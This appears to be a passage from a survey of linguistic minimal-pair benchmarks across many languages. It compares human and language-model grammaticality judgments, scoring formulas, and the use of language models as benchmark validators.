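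| Model A | 80 | 8 | 88% | 86% |
| Model B | 68 | 20 | 88% | 77% |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish Model A from Model B. All of Model A's mistakes are on pairs that people disagree about, while Model B gets 12 pairs wrong that almost everyone gets right.

Warstadt and colleagues correlated human and model accuracy across BLiMP's 67 paradigms. The neural models' accuracy correlated moderately with people's, and GPT-2's correlated most strongly. But the models correlated more strongly with each other, and the correlation between the LSTM and Transformer-XL was 0.9. The models therefore share some difficulties that people don't have, although the LSTM and Transformer-XL were also trained on similar text.

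### A dispute over 80 sentences

The difference between being right and being human-like also matters in a dispute that began in 2023. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences covering eight phenomena. Half of the sentences were grammatical. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, which gave 2,400 answers. They also put the question to 80 native speakers, each of whom judged the ten sentences of one phenomenon ten times.

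The models answered correctly 57.2% of the time and said yes 74.7% of the time. Since half the sentences were grammatical, these figures imply that the models accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. People did not differ significantly from the models on grammatical sentences but were far better at rejecting ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a human-like command of language.

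The models also changed their answer in about 22% of consecutive trials with the same sentence. People were more consistent than the models on ungrammatical sentences. But the models ran with default settings, which add some randomness to each answer. If a model gives its preferred answer with probability 7/8, independently on each trial, it will change its answer in 2 × 7/8 × 1/8 ≈ 22% of consecutive trials. The changes are therefore evidence of uncertainty, but not necessarily of having no rule at all.

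Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a matching counterpart for each sentence and compared the probabilities within each pair. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People also did poorly on center embedding, scoring 47.1%.

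Comparing sentences in pairs cancels a general tendency to say yes, but this alone cannot explain the improvement. If the yes/no answers came from noisy internal scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for grammatical and one for ungrammatical sentences, then accepting 82% of grammatical sentences and two thirds of ungrammatical ones would correspond to only about 63% accuracy in a forced choice. The rest of the gain must come from matching the sentences' content or from information in the models' probabilities that their yes/no answers did not reflect.

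Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also gave four models the instruction that people had seen, which asked for one letter if the sentence was correct and another if it was not. The bias toward yes disappeared in all except davinci2. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels more often than people did.

They also questioned the labels. Dentella and colleagues count "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants who judged such sentences accepted them. On another phenomenon, participants fell into two groups, one following the labels and the other accepting every sentence, including those that use "themselves" for one person. Dentella and colleagues attribute people's deviations from the labels mainly to tiredness, distraction and limited variation between speakers. Distraction would not easily produce two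 clear groups, so the retest has the better evidence on this point.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that the retest had judged people on single sentences but models on pairs. When they looked for a single cut-off in the retest's probabilities, even the best one classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, close to the 59.0% and 55.6% from the original questions. They also pointed out that the 80 sentences had been online before the newer models took the test, so these models might have seen them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues later replied to the cut-off argument that even a model that knows the grammar would give overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

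The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree about which ability matters. Dentella and colleagues focus on judging single sentences, while Hu, Mahowald and colleagues focus on the knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) largely supports the second view and argues that the 2023 findings need strong qualification.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are the most relevant to the original claim, because these models judged single sentences under the same instruction as people. Unless these models had memorized the items, the 2023 finding describes early models, not language models in general. The 89% that Ide and colleagues got with yes/no questions supports this less directly, because their method compares two "Yes" probabilities, so a model could answer yes to every sentence and still score 100%. Leivada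 and her colleagues rightly point out that a model that matches the labels more often than people do is not necessarily human-like.

### Comparing the size of preferences

A stricter test is whether the difference in the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences is larger where people's preference is stronger. For each of the 80 sentences, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues subtracted the counterpart's surprisal (negative log-probability) from the sentence's own, then correlated the difference with the share of people who had accepted the sentence. The correlations were −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, so people tended to accept sentences that had lower surprisal than their counterparts.

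Suijkerbuijk and colleagues find this comparison odd, because the participants never saw the counterparts. They also got a very high correlation when they tried the same method on Dutch. One likely reason is that the calculation mixes grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If a model gets every pair right, the difference is negative for every grammatical sentence and positive for every ungrammatical one. People accept grammatical sentences far more often, so the correlation will be strong even if the size of the difference is unrelated to acceptability within each group.

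Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, proposed comparing the differences within pairs directly. The criterion first converts human ratings and model scores to standard deviations from their respective averages, then subtracts the unacceptable sentence's value from the acceptable one's. If the results are Δh for people and Δm for the model, the model passes on a pair if

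Δh and Δm have the same sign, and |Δh − Δm| < δ

where δ is the largest deviation allowed. Suppose people rate the acceptable sentence 1.2 standard deviations higher, and the model scores it 0.4 higher. The model is right in a forced choice. It also passes with δ = 1, because the two differences are 0.8 apart, but fails with δ = 0.5.

Vázquez Martínez applied the criterion to 2,365 pairs from the LI-Adger data, for which Sprouse and Almeida's earlier experiments provided ratings by magnitude estimation. The models were several versions of BERT and a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it:

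| Model and score | Forced choice | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classifier trained on CoLA | 93.6% | 56.1% | 30.7% |
| BERT, pseudo-log-likelihood | 86.6% | 65.8% | 37.8% |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 75.3% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Trigram model, total log-probability | 67.1% | 32.9% | 16.5% |

The classifier has the best forced-choice score but barely beats the trigram model when the size of the difference must also match. This is probably because of how it computes scores. It multiplies a label of +1 or −1 by its confidence in that label, so a confident classifier scores most sentences near +1 or −1. It can then get the direction right in almost every pair and still treat small contrasts like large ones.

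Human averages contain errors, so a second group of raters would also miss the limit on some pairs. Their score would be the right comparison for the models' drop to 38% or less, which does not mean that the models capture only 38% of what people know. A model could also pass on many pairs by giving all of them the same moderate difference. Correlations avoid that problem, but the human and model differences correlated at no more than 0.39, so these models are still far from human by that measure.

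The criterion also uses human ratings as the standard for the direction of a preference. This hardly affected the results. With δ = 5, which in practice tests only the direction, the classifier scored 92.5% instead of 93.6%. Vázquez Martínez nevertheless considers it counterproductive to score people against expert labels, because the labels are based on theories that may change, and those theories are based on human judgments.

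The Dutch ratings allow a similar comparison for a more recent kind of model. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues averaged the rating difference within pairs for each of their 22 phenomena and compared it with the average difference in SLOR from the Dutch GPT-2 large. The correlation was 0.49, so people and the model agree to some extent on which phenomena have the clearest contrasts. But with only 22 data points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.76.

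For single sentences, the correlation between SLOR and ratings was also positive, but very weak among the ungrammatical ones. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues take this as a sign that language models have not learned the underlying generalizations in all their detail. The correlation may be weak partly because each ungrammatical sentence had only about ten ratings, half as many as each grammatical one. SLOR scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the error, because SLOR corrects for length and word frequency but not for how unusual a sentence's message is. The model's accuracy of over 90% on Dutch pairs is therefore good evidence that it usually prefers the right sentence, but not that it can tell a mild error from a serious one.

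## Human and model accuracy across languages

The same model can get very different scores on two benchmarks for the same language. Taktasheva and colleagues ran multilingual models on six suites and compared scores on grammatical agreement. Between suites for the same language, scores differed by up to 15 percentage points in English, 20 in Chinese and 35 in Russian. A ten-point gap between a Russian score and a Turkish one might therefore be due to the benchmarks rather than the languages.

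### Why the percentages don't line up

The suites cover different phenomena, and some phenomena are much harder than others. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how multilingual models learn to translate, tested basic grammar in several languages. For Japanese, it left out the JBLiMP phenomena with long-range dependencies, on which models had scored as low as 17%, and kept four on which they had reached at least 85%. For Chinese, it kept only phenomena on which earlier models had exceeded 85%. This selection is sensible for a basic check, but scores on such subsets can't show which language a model knows better.

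Human judges also get different amounts of help. The Russian judges had guidelines with example pairs for every paradigm and did ten training items. The Romanian judges did two practice trials and then simply picked the more natural sentence.

Researchers also used different scoring formulas, with total log-probability for English and Turkish, a per-token measure for Russian and Urdu, SLOR for Romanian, and mainly a per-byte score for Tatar. Tokenization can also affect accuracy. Across the 101 languages of *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, models did worse when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one, but in Turkish, three of the four models tested for this showed a weak effect in the opposite direction.

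The table below includes three suites not yet discussed. For *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) had Turkish speakers rate single sentences. For *UrBLiMP*, Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025) had Urdu speakers judge pairs. For *TatBLiMP*, Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) had a native speaker approve each Tatar pair.

| Suite | Human task | Judges | Individual agreement | Aggregate agreement | Best model tested |
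|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | Forced choice | 20 per pair | 88.6% | 96.4% | GPT-2, 81.5% |
| QFrBLiMP (Quebec French) | Forced choice | 12 per pair | 86% | 93.4% | – |
| JBLiMP (Japanese) | Judging pairs | 15 per pair | 90.9% | 100%, by filtering | About 75% |
| BLiMP-RO (Romanian) | Forced choice | 50 to 56 per pair | 96% | 99.8% | RoBERT, 92% |
| UrBLiMP (Urdu) | Judging pairs | At least 3 per pair | 96.1% | – | Llama-3-70B, 94.7% |
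| RuBLiMP (Russian) | Forced choice | 144 in all | – | 99.2% | ruGPT-3.5, 95.9% |
| CLiMP (Chinese) | Judging pairs | – | 95.8%, kind unclear | – | Chinese BERT, 81.8% |
| SLING (Chinese) | Judging pairs | – | 97.1%, kind unclear | – | Chinese BERT, 84.8% |
| ZhoBLiMP (Chinese) | Forced choice | 5 per pair | – | – | – |
| BLiMP-NL (Dutch) | Ratings, 1 to 7 | About 30 per pair | None | None | GPT-2 large, 92% |
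| TurBLiMP (Turkish) | Ratings, 1 to 7 | 30 in all | None | None | EuroLLM, 93.8% |
| TatBLiMP (Tatar) | Approval of each pair | 1 per pair | None | None | TATlit, 97.5% |

"None" means that the suite has no human accuracy figure, while a dash means only that the table omits it. The French figures are based on Tang and Qu's recount, which counts ties as disagreement with the label. In their abstracts, Xiang and colleagues describe CLiMP's figure as human agreement with the labels, and Song and colleagues describe SLING's as human performance. Either figure could therefore count single judgments or majorities. "Best" refers only to the models that each team tested, which range from GPT-2 to models released in 2026.

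Human accuracy figures are comparable only within a column. The Romanian figure of 96% counts single answers, while the Russian figure of 99.2% counts pooled votes. RoBERT and ruGPT-3.5 look equally close to human level when compared with these figures, at about four and three points below. But when the Romanian votes are pooled, the majority is right on 507 of 508 items (99.8%), which puts RoBERT 7.5 points behind, compared with 3.3 for ruGPT-3.5.

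On Russian pairs that replace a negative pronoun with an indefinite one, as in "He never goes to the theatre" and "He ever goes to the theatre", the pooled human vote was right every time, while ruGPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. Pooled votes can't show whether individual speakers sometimes hesitated.

### Turkish: ratings instead of accuracy

Başar and colleagues wrote ten pairs by hand for each of 16 phenomena. They then used BERTurk, a masked language model for Turkish, to generate replacement words at random positions, and checked and corrected each one until they had 100 pairs per phenomenon. A final, fully automatic round of substitutions produced 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. BERTurk is also one of the 13 models they tested, so the vocabulary may suit it unusually well, although both sentences of a pair usually share the replaced words.

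Thirty native speakers, 17 of them linguistics students, each rated 216 sentences from 1 to 7. Ninety-six of the sentences came from the main benchmark, six per phenomenon, and the rest tested word order and subordination. The ratings cover about 0.6% of the 16,000 main pairs. They don't provide a human accuracy to compare with the models', but they show how differently people rate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the table, the human gap is the difference between the average ratings of the two, in standard deviations, and the other columns are model accuracies.

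| Phenomenon | Human gap | Goldfish, 5 MB | BERTurk | EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 1.00 | 93.7% | 51.2% | 79.3% |
| Passives | 1.06 | 100.0% | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| Nominalization | 1.15 | 66.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Determiners | 1.20 | 18.1% | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| Ellipsis | 1.36 | 33.0% | 87.5% | 73.2% |
| Subject agreement | 1.80 | 44.4% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| Suspended affixation | 2.14 | 57.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

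People were least able to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences on islands, passives and nominalization. The island pairs test which question words can appear inside a relative clause ("what" can, but "why" can't). The passive pairs test whether a sentence like "In the morning, it was run in the school yard" can also contain "by the students". The nominalization pairs test whether the suffix that turns a verb into a noun suits the main verb. Even on islands, 26 of the 30 participants rated the acceptable sentences higher on average.

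The weakest model scored 100% on the passive pairs. It is one of the Goldfish models, a family of small models each trained on a single language, and its training text was only five megabytes. Its perfect score is not evidence that it has learned the rule, because the acceptable passive lacks the phrase "by the students" and is therefore shorter, and total log-probability tends to be higher for shorter sentences. On determiners, where the acceptable sentence has an extra *bir* ("a"), the same model scored 18%.

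Ellipsis is better evidence of a real weakness, because both sentences contain the same words. Turkish allows the first verb to be left out, as in "In the shop, the jacket Pelin and the trousers Cem chose", only if the subject and object come in the same order in both halves. Accuracy across all 13 models ranged from 14.9% to 87.5%. Some scores probably fell far below chance because the acceptable example puts the object first in both halves, while the unacceptable one switches to the more common subject-object order in the second. A model that follows the common order and ignores the first half will choose the wrong sentence.

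Four models had nearly the same overall accuracy: EuroLLM (93.8%), BERTurk (93.7%), the Turkish cosmosGPT (93.6%) and Gemma 3 12B (93.6%). But only BERTurk's probability differences correlated significantly with the gaps in human ratings across the 16 phenomena, at 0.65 (95% interval about 0.23 to 0.87). The other three had correlations of 0.17 to 0.25. BERTurk's near-chance accuracy on islands raises its correlation, because people's preference is also weakest there.

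Turkish allows all six orders of subject (S), object (O) and verb (V). Başar and colleagues used this to test whether a model still recognizes a wrong case ending when the words move. They rearranged 100 pairs with one object and 100 with two. These are the results for one object:

| Order | Share in a Turkish treebank | Human gap | EuroLLM | BERTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 59.5% | 1.98 | 97% | 99% |
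| SVO | 5.9% | 1.92 | 91% | 98% |
| OSV | 4.5% | 1.81 | 81% | 99% |
| OVS | 22.4% | 1.70 | 89% | 100% |
| VSO | 6.8% | 1.68 | 82% | 96% |
| VOS | 0.9% | 1.75 | 84% | 96% |

The human gap shrinks by at most 15%, while EuroLLM makes roughly six times as many errors in its worst order as in SOV. BERTurk's accuracy hardly changes here, but in sentences with two objects it falls to 74% in the rare VOS order. A Turkish benchmark with only SOV sentences would therefore overstate how reliably EuroLLM handles case. English word order is too fixed for a similar test.

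The results for subordination are less clear. When Başar and colleagues put the one-object sentences inside another clause with the common suffix *-DIK* ("She thinks that I love this song"), the human gap stayed almost the same, at 1.95, but EuroLLM's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89%. With two adverbial suffixes, the human gap fell by about half, to 0.98 and 0.92, while BERTurk still scored 97% or more. Some of the adverbial sentences have odd meanings, like "She left while I was loving this song", so they don't conclude that adverbial clauses are harder in themselves.

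### Romanian: the same items for people and models

BLiMP-RO tested people and models on the same 508 hand-written items, which makes the comparison between them more direct. Popa and colleagues also tested the models on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP, which covers only agreement.

| | BLiMP-RO, hand-written | Same choice as a participant | MultiBLiMP, Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 93.1% | None |
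| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92% | 89.8% | 98% |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90% | 88.1% | 95% |
| EuroLLM 9B (multilingual) | 82% | 80.6% | 96% |
| Salamandra 7B (multilingual) | 82% | 80.2% | 94% |

The Romanian models are closer to human accuracy than the multilingual ones, although RoGPT2 has only 124 million parameters. RoBERT scores 3.7 points below people, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.8. On agreement alone, EuroLLM slightly outscores RoGPT2, so most of the difference between Romanian and multilingual models doesn't appear in the MultiBLiMP figures. Popa and colleagues used SLOR for both benchmarks. If SLOR corrects too much for larger models, as Tjuatja and colleagues' English results suggest, EuroLLM's 82% may be somewhat too low, but EuroLLM still scored 96% on agreement with the same correction.

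The results by grammatical domain can't be compared in the same way. On object marking, people scored 90.1% and RoBERT scored 95.9%, but Claude wrote most of the 389 pairs in RoBERT's score, and the human score excludes those pairs.

The small models that Popa and colleagues trained on video captions gained about nine points in accuracy with every tenfold increase in text, up to about eight million words. With a million words of text, models trained on a mixture of children's books, subtitles and speech to children scored four to five points higher than those trained on captions.

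### Urdu: what the 96.1% measures

The abstract of *UrBLiMP* describes 96.10% as inter-annotator agreement, which would be how often judges agree with each other. In the body of the paper it is the mean human accuracy over the 19 paradigms, or how often the judges matched the label. The paper gives agreement between judges separately, as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

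kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the acceptable sentence came first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.89 means two judges gave the same answer about 94.5% of the time.

Adeeba and colleagues recruited 17 native Urdu speakers, four of them linguists. Each practiced on at least 20 pairs and then judged about 190, for a total of about 3,230 judgments. Because each pair needed at least three judgments, the raters covered at most about 1,080 of the benchmark's 5,696 pairs. The researchers made the pairs by searching a treebank and a large collection of web text for suitable sentences and then editing them.

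LLaMA-3-70B did best of 20 models, with an average of 94.7% over the ten phenomena. Averaged in the same way, people score 96.3%.

| Phenomenon | People | LLaMA-3-70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific agreement | 94.2% | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Experiencer subjects | 93.9% | 95.8% | 84.2% |
| Noun-adjective agreement | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 95.7% | 87.1% | 94.9% |
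| Average of all ten | 96.3% | 94.7% | 92.4% |

Honorific agreement requires a plural verb for a single respected person. An experiencer subject takes a special form, as in *mujhe yeh blog post pasand aya* ("I liked this blog post", literally "to me this blog post liking came"). LLaMA scored higher than people on these two phenomena, but the differences could be chance because each human figure is based on only about 170 judgments. It scored nearly nine points lower than people on subject-verb agreement, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. The models had particular trouble when the verb was far from its subject, as in a sentence about a female teacher who, "after teaching the lesson", sits comfortably on a chair and sleeps.

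The models also fail on different phenomena, which can't be seen from their averages. LLaMA is weakest on subject-verb agreement, where Gemma is close to human accuracy. Gemma is weakest on the two phenomena where LLaMA does especially well. Adeeba and colleagues found no significant difference among LLaMA, two Gemma models and Alif, an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training on Urdu. But with only ten phenomena to compare, they could detect a difference between models only if it was fairly consistent across phenomena.

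Extra training to follow instructions made the Gemma models worse at this task. On experiencer subjects, the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 84% to 56%.

### Tatar: small models ahead of large ones

Saetov and Gaynullin adapted 15 of TurBLiMP's phenomena for Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers. They added one of their own, the rule that a noun stays singular after a number (*biş kitap*, "five book"). According to the body of the paper, about 26% of the acceptable sentences come from existing prose and poetry, 32% are adapted from TurBLiMP, and 42% were composed by hand from vocabulary found in a corpus. The abstract, however, describes all of them as coming from Tatar literary prose. To make the unacceptable version, a program usually changes one morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word.

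| Model | Parameters | Training on Tatar | Total log-probability | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit | 478 million | Tatar only | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Goldfish | 125 million | Tatar only | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Tweety | 7 billion | Adapted to Tatar | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Not documented | 92.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | Not documented | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | Lists Tatar | 81.1% | 70.8% |
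| gpt-oss | 120 billion | Not documented | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | Lightly tuned | 73.6% | 63.9% |

TATlit, with 125 million parameters, outscored models with hundreds of times as many. It was trained on literary Tatar and may have seen some of the literary test sentences, but about three quarters of the acceptable sentences come from other sources. Saetov and Gaynullin call the four large models "frontier" models, but all four have open weights, which make sentence probabilities available. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

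Dividing the total score by the number of bytes lowers the large models' accuracy by 8 to 13 points and that of the two Tatar-only models by less than two. For several phenomena, the error is an addition, such as a plural ending or the phrase "by the students", so the total score favors the shorter, correct sentence. This may explain part of the large models' accuracy on total scores. But dividing by length favors longer sentences, so the per-byte score isn't neutral on these pairs either.

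No independent group of speakers judged the Tatar pairs, so human accuracy on them is unknown. TATlit would match the labels more often than an individual speaker if human accuracy were 96%, as for Romanian, but would make more than twice as many errors as a speaker if it were 99%. Saetov and Gaynullin plan to collect graded ratings.

### Agreement in 101 languages

The opposite strategy is to test one phenomenon in many languages with one procedure. Jaap Jumelet and colleagues did this for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which covers the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects in number, person or gender. They used Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks with a shared annotation scheme, and UniMorph, a database of word forms. For each language, their program

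1. finds sentences with a noun or pronoun as subject and a verb that depends on it;
2. checks from the treebank whether the language really requires agreement;
3. replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender;
4. selects at most 100 pairs per condition, with a varied mix of words and distances.

The check in step 2 prevents errors that a direct translation of English pairs would introduce. In Turkish, "The boys are walking" can be *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. In the treebanks, only 16% of plural subjects that precede their verb have a plural verb. A pair that labelled the singular verb as wrong would penalize a model for preferring a grammatical sentence, so the program discards it.

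For each condition, such as plural subjects before the verb, the program tests whether the matching form occurs significantly more than 90% of the time. It removes conditions where the rate is significantly below 90% and keeps the uncertain ones. Small treebanks often have too few examples for a significant result. If a condition has 21 examples and all of them agree, a true rate of 90% would still produce that result with probability 0.9²¹, or about 11%. This isn't significant at the 10% level the researchers used, even before their correction for multiple tests.

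The final set has 128,321 pairs. Native speakers didn't validate it systematically, although the team made spot checks and corrected the data for some languages on experts' advice. A low score in a small language can therefore mean that the model is weak or that some labels are wrong. The Goldfish models, which are small and each trained on only one language, help separate these explanations. If the Goldfish model for a language scores 97%, the labels must largely match how people write that language, and a large multilingual model's score of 75% probably reflects a weakness in that model. If every model does badly, the cause remains unclear.

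Of 42 multilingual models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did best, each averaging 90.2%. Both scored about 98% on the most common tenth of the languages, but on the least common 60%, Llama scored 81% and Gemma 78%. On the 70 languages that have Goldfish models, those models averaged 93.8%, compared with 92.6% for Llama and 93.2% for Gemma. In 14 languages, a Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. Post-training, which turns a model into a chat assistant, lowered accuracy by about three points.

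### Polarity items in 33 languages

Arzu Burcu Güven and colleagues applied a similar approach to negative polarity items in *BLiMPPI*. Their program finds a polarity item in a treebank sentence, locates the word that permits it, and removes or replaces that word. In Turkish, *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") becomes ungrammatical if the negated verb *yapmadı* is replaced with *yaptı* ("did"). The 12,866 pairs also include Romance and Slavic words, such as those for "nobody", that must occur with a negated verb.

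Building pairs for polarity items takes more knowledge of each language than building them for agreement. The researchers took lists of polarity items from linguistic descriptions where they could, and otherwise looked for words that occur mostly in negative contexts. They developed the pairs for seven languages with linguists or native speakers, and asked speakers of 17 others to inspect up to 30 pairs each. The speakers flagged a fault in 61 of 638 judgments, or 9.6%. The rate was 20% for German and 30% for English, where changing the context more often leaves a grammatical sentence with another meaning. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because two thirds of each sample were the pairs on which models most strongly favored the right or wrong sentence. The researchers then corrected or removed flagged pairs and fixed systematic errors.

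Gemma 3 27B again did well, averaging 97.9% across the languages. All 12 multilingual models scored above 98% on English, but their mean for Icelandic was 77.7%. A 5-gram model averaged 63.2%. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the rest. Güven and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a 5-gram baseline for every benchmark, which would also help show whether one language's pairs are easier than another's.

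The number of pairs ranges from 6 for Indonesian to 4,199 for Russian, but every language counts equally in the mean. A single pair changes the Indonesian score by almost 17 percentage points.

Güven and colleagues also compared their results with those from MultiBLiMP for six models in 28 shared languages. The models averaged 89.7% on polarity items and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP's agreement items. Gemma 3 27B scored nearly the same on both, but OLMo 2 32B scored 11.3 points lower on polarity items. Accuracy on agreement is a poor predictor of accuracy on the rest of a language's grammar, particularly for models that have seen little text in that language.

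### An English list of phenomena

Many suites derive from BLiMP, whose phenomena reflect what linguists have found interesting about English. Saetov and Gaynullin raise this as the main objection to their own benchmark, TatBLiMP. It took its list of phenomena from TurBLiMP, which had followed BLiMP, and it leaves out what they think a Tatar speaker would notice most.

Their main example is vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a Tatar suffix to match those of the word it attaches to. "Books" is *китаплар*, with the suffix *-лар*, and *китапләр* is wrong. TatBLiMP can't include this pair because it covers only phenomena that come from TurBLiMP or are documented imitations of a foreign pattern, and vowel harmony is neither. Its unacceptable sentences also may contain only real words, and a violation of vowel harmony always produces a non-word.

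Non-words are banned because a model may assign a low probability to a form like *китапләр* simply because it has never seen it. In TurBLiMP, for example, the pairs on irregular verbs contrast *ölür* ("dies") with the nonexistent *öler*, and every model scored above 99% on them, including the one trained on five megabytes of text. But non-words don't always make a pair easy. Taktasheva and colleagues built some Russian pairs by adding a prefix to a verb that can't take it, and their best model scored 86.9% on these, compared with 100% for people.

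Saetov and Gaynullin propose allowing non-words but controlling for the problem by changing a single sound, matching the frequency of the stems, and reporting both the total and the per-byte score. Even with these controls, a model could prefer *китаплар* to *китапләр* from memory, because the first is a common word and the second never occurs, though they share a stem. Invented stems would be a stronger test. If a model has never seen a stem with either suffix and still prefers the harmonic one, it must have learned something more general than a list of words.

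Inheriting a list of phenomena also gives different tests the same name. "Island effects" concern moving a question word out of a structure in English BLiMP, which question words can stay inside a relative clause in TurBLiMP, and whether a question word stands inside or outside a participial clause in TatBLiMP. So Qwen3's 51% on Tatar islands and GPT-2's 70.6% on English ones don't measure the same ability.

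The objection applies less to suites that add a language's own constructions. BLiMP-RO tests clitics and object marking, and UrBLiMP tests honorifics and ergativity (a special marking of the subject in certain past-tense sentences). Saetov and Gaynullin themselves dropped TurBLiMP's determiner pairs because a native speaker found no such rule in Tatar. Adding language-specific constructions makes a suite a better test of its language, but makes its average score harder to compare with those of other suites.

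### What a comparable design would hold fixed

A comparison needs a shared core of contrasts that speakers in every language confirm, such as agreement where it is obligatory. Each language's own phenomena belong in a separate score. Within the core, the following should be the same across languages:

- the method of making pairs, the number of pairs per contrast, and the rules for removing them;
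- how researchers recruit and instruct the judges, and how many judge each pair;
- the pairs themselves for people and models, with both individual and aggregate agreement reported;
- the scoring formulas, ideally on pairs whose sentences have equal length.

Monolingual models with the same design and matched training text would reduce the differences caused by unequal exposure to each language, although their tokenizers couldn't be identical. Matching the text by file size isn't enough, because a gigabyte of Tatar contains roughly half as many letters as a gigabyte of English, since each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes.

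MultiBLiMP already tests the same phenomenon with the same method in every language, and it mainly lacks human judgments. The Russian judges needed about ten seconds per pair. At that speed, 20 judgments on each of 100 random pairs would take five to six hours of judging per language, or about 560 hours for all 101. If support varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, each language's individual agreement would have a margin of error of about three points. Finding suitable speakers of the smaller languages would probably be harder than paying for their time.

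## Whether language models can replace human validators

Human validation is slow and hardest to arrange in languages with few speakers or researchers. A commercial language model can judge thousands of pairs quickly and cheaply. It may also match linguists' labels better than people do, as GPT-4 did in the retest by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues. Its vocabulary is larger than any single judge's, whereas unfamiliar words often left White and Arase's annotators unable to decide.

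A language model used as a validator may share the errors of the models the benchmark is meant to test, since both were trained on similar text. If both rate the ungrammatical sentence in a valid pair higher, the validator will reject the pair, and the benchmark will lose an item that would have exposed the error. Tang and Qu tested whether this happens.

### Three models against panels of people

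Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to check 348 BLiMP pairs and 1,693 QFrBLiMP pairs. Each model did two tasks:

- In forced choice, it answered the question that the human judges had answered. It flagged a pair if it chose the sentence labelled unacceptable.
- In the rating task, it scored single sentences from 1 to 5 and never saw both sentences of a pair in the same request. It flagged a pair unless the intended sentence scored higher, so a tie counted as a flag.

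The majority vote of the three forced choices served as a seventh validator.

For comparison, they shuffled each pair's human judges 1,000 times and treated the first one, three or five as a validation panel. The judges from the sixth onward were held out to decide whether the label had support. In the table, "found" is the share of unsupported labels that a validator flagged, "correct" is the share of its flags that were on unsupported labels, and "agreement" is how often it preferred the same sentence as the held-out majority.

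| Validator | BLiMP: found | Correct | Agreement | QFrBLiMP: found | Correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 47% | 16% | 86.9% | 50% | 22% | 86.2% |
| 3 judges | 46% | 26% | 91.9% | 50% | 35% | 91.3% |
| 5 judges | 44% | 32% | 93.4% | 49% | 43% | 92.9% |
| Gemini, forced choice | 9% | 36% | 95.3% | 41% | 33% | 91.4% |
| Claude, forced choice | 20% | 26% | 94.0% | 46% | 30% | 90.3% |
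| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 17% | 21% | 93.7% | 38% | 28% | 90.4% |
| Three-model panel | 11% | 29% | 94.9% | 39% | 34% | 91.7% |
| Gemini, ratings | 39% | 19% | 90.1% | 75% | 18% | 77.9% |
| Claude, ratings | 52% | 13% | 82.7% | 68% | 18% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, ratings | 38% | 9% | 81.2% | 68% | 14% | 73.5% |

On BLiMP, the forced-choice models agreed with the held-out majority more often than five judges did, but they found far fewer unsupported labels than one judge did. Both can be true because 329 of the 348 labels have support, so models that rarely flag a label will usually agree with the majority. The three-model panel flagged six pairs, and only two of them were among the 19 with unsupported labels.

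| | Supported labels accepted | Unsupported labels flagged | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-model panel | 325 of 329 | 2 of 19 | 327 of 348 (94.0%) |
| Accepting every label unread | 329 of 329 | 0 of 19 | 329 of 348 (94.5%) |

The panel's published agreement is 94.9% because that figure counts only the held-out judges. Agreement is high because most labels are right, and a validator that accepted every label without reading the sentences would score slightly higher. Flags raise agreement only if more than half of them are correct, and no model or human panel reached that rate on either benchmark. High agreement is therefore not evidence that a validator can find bad labels.

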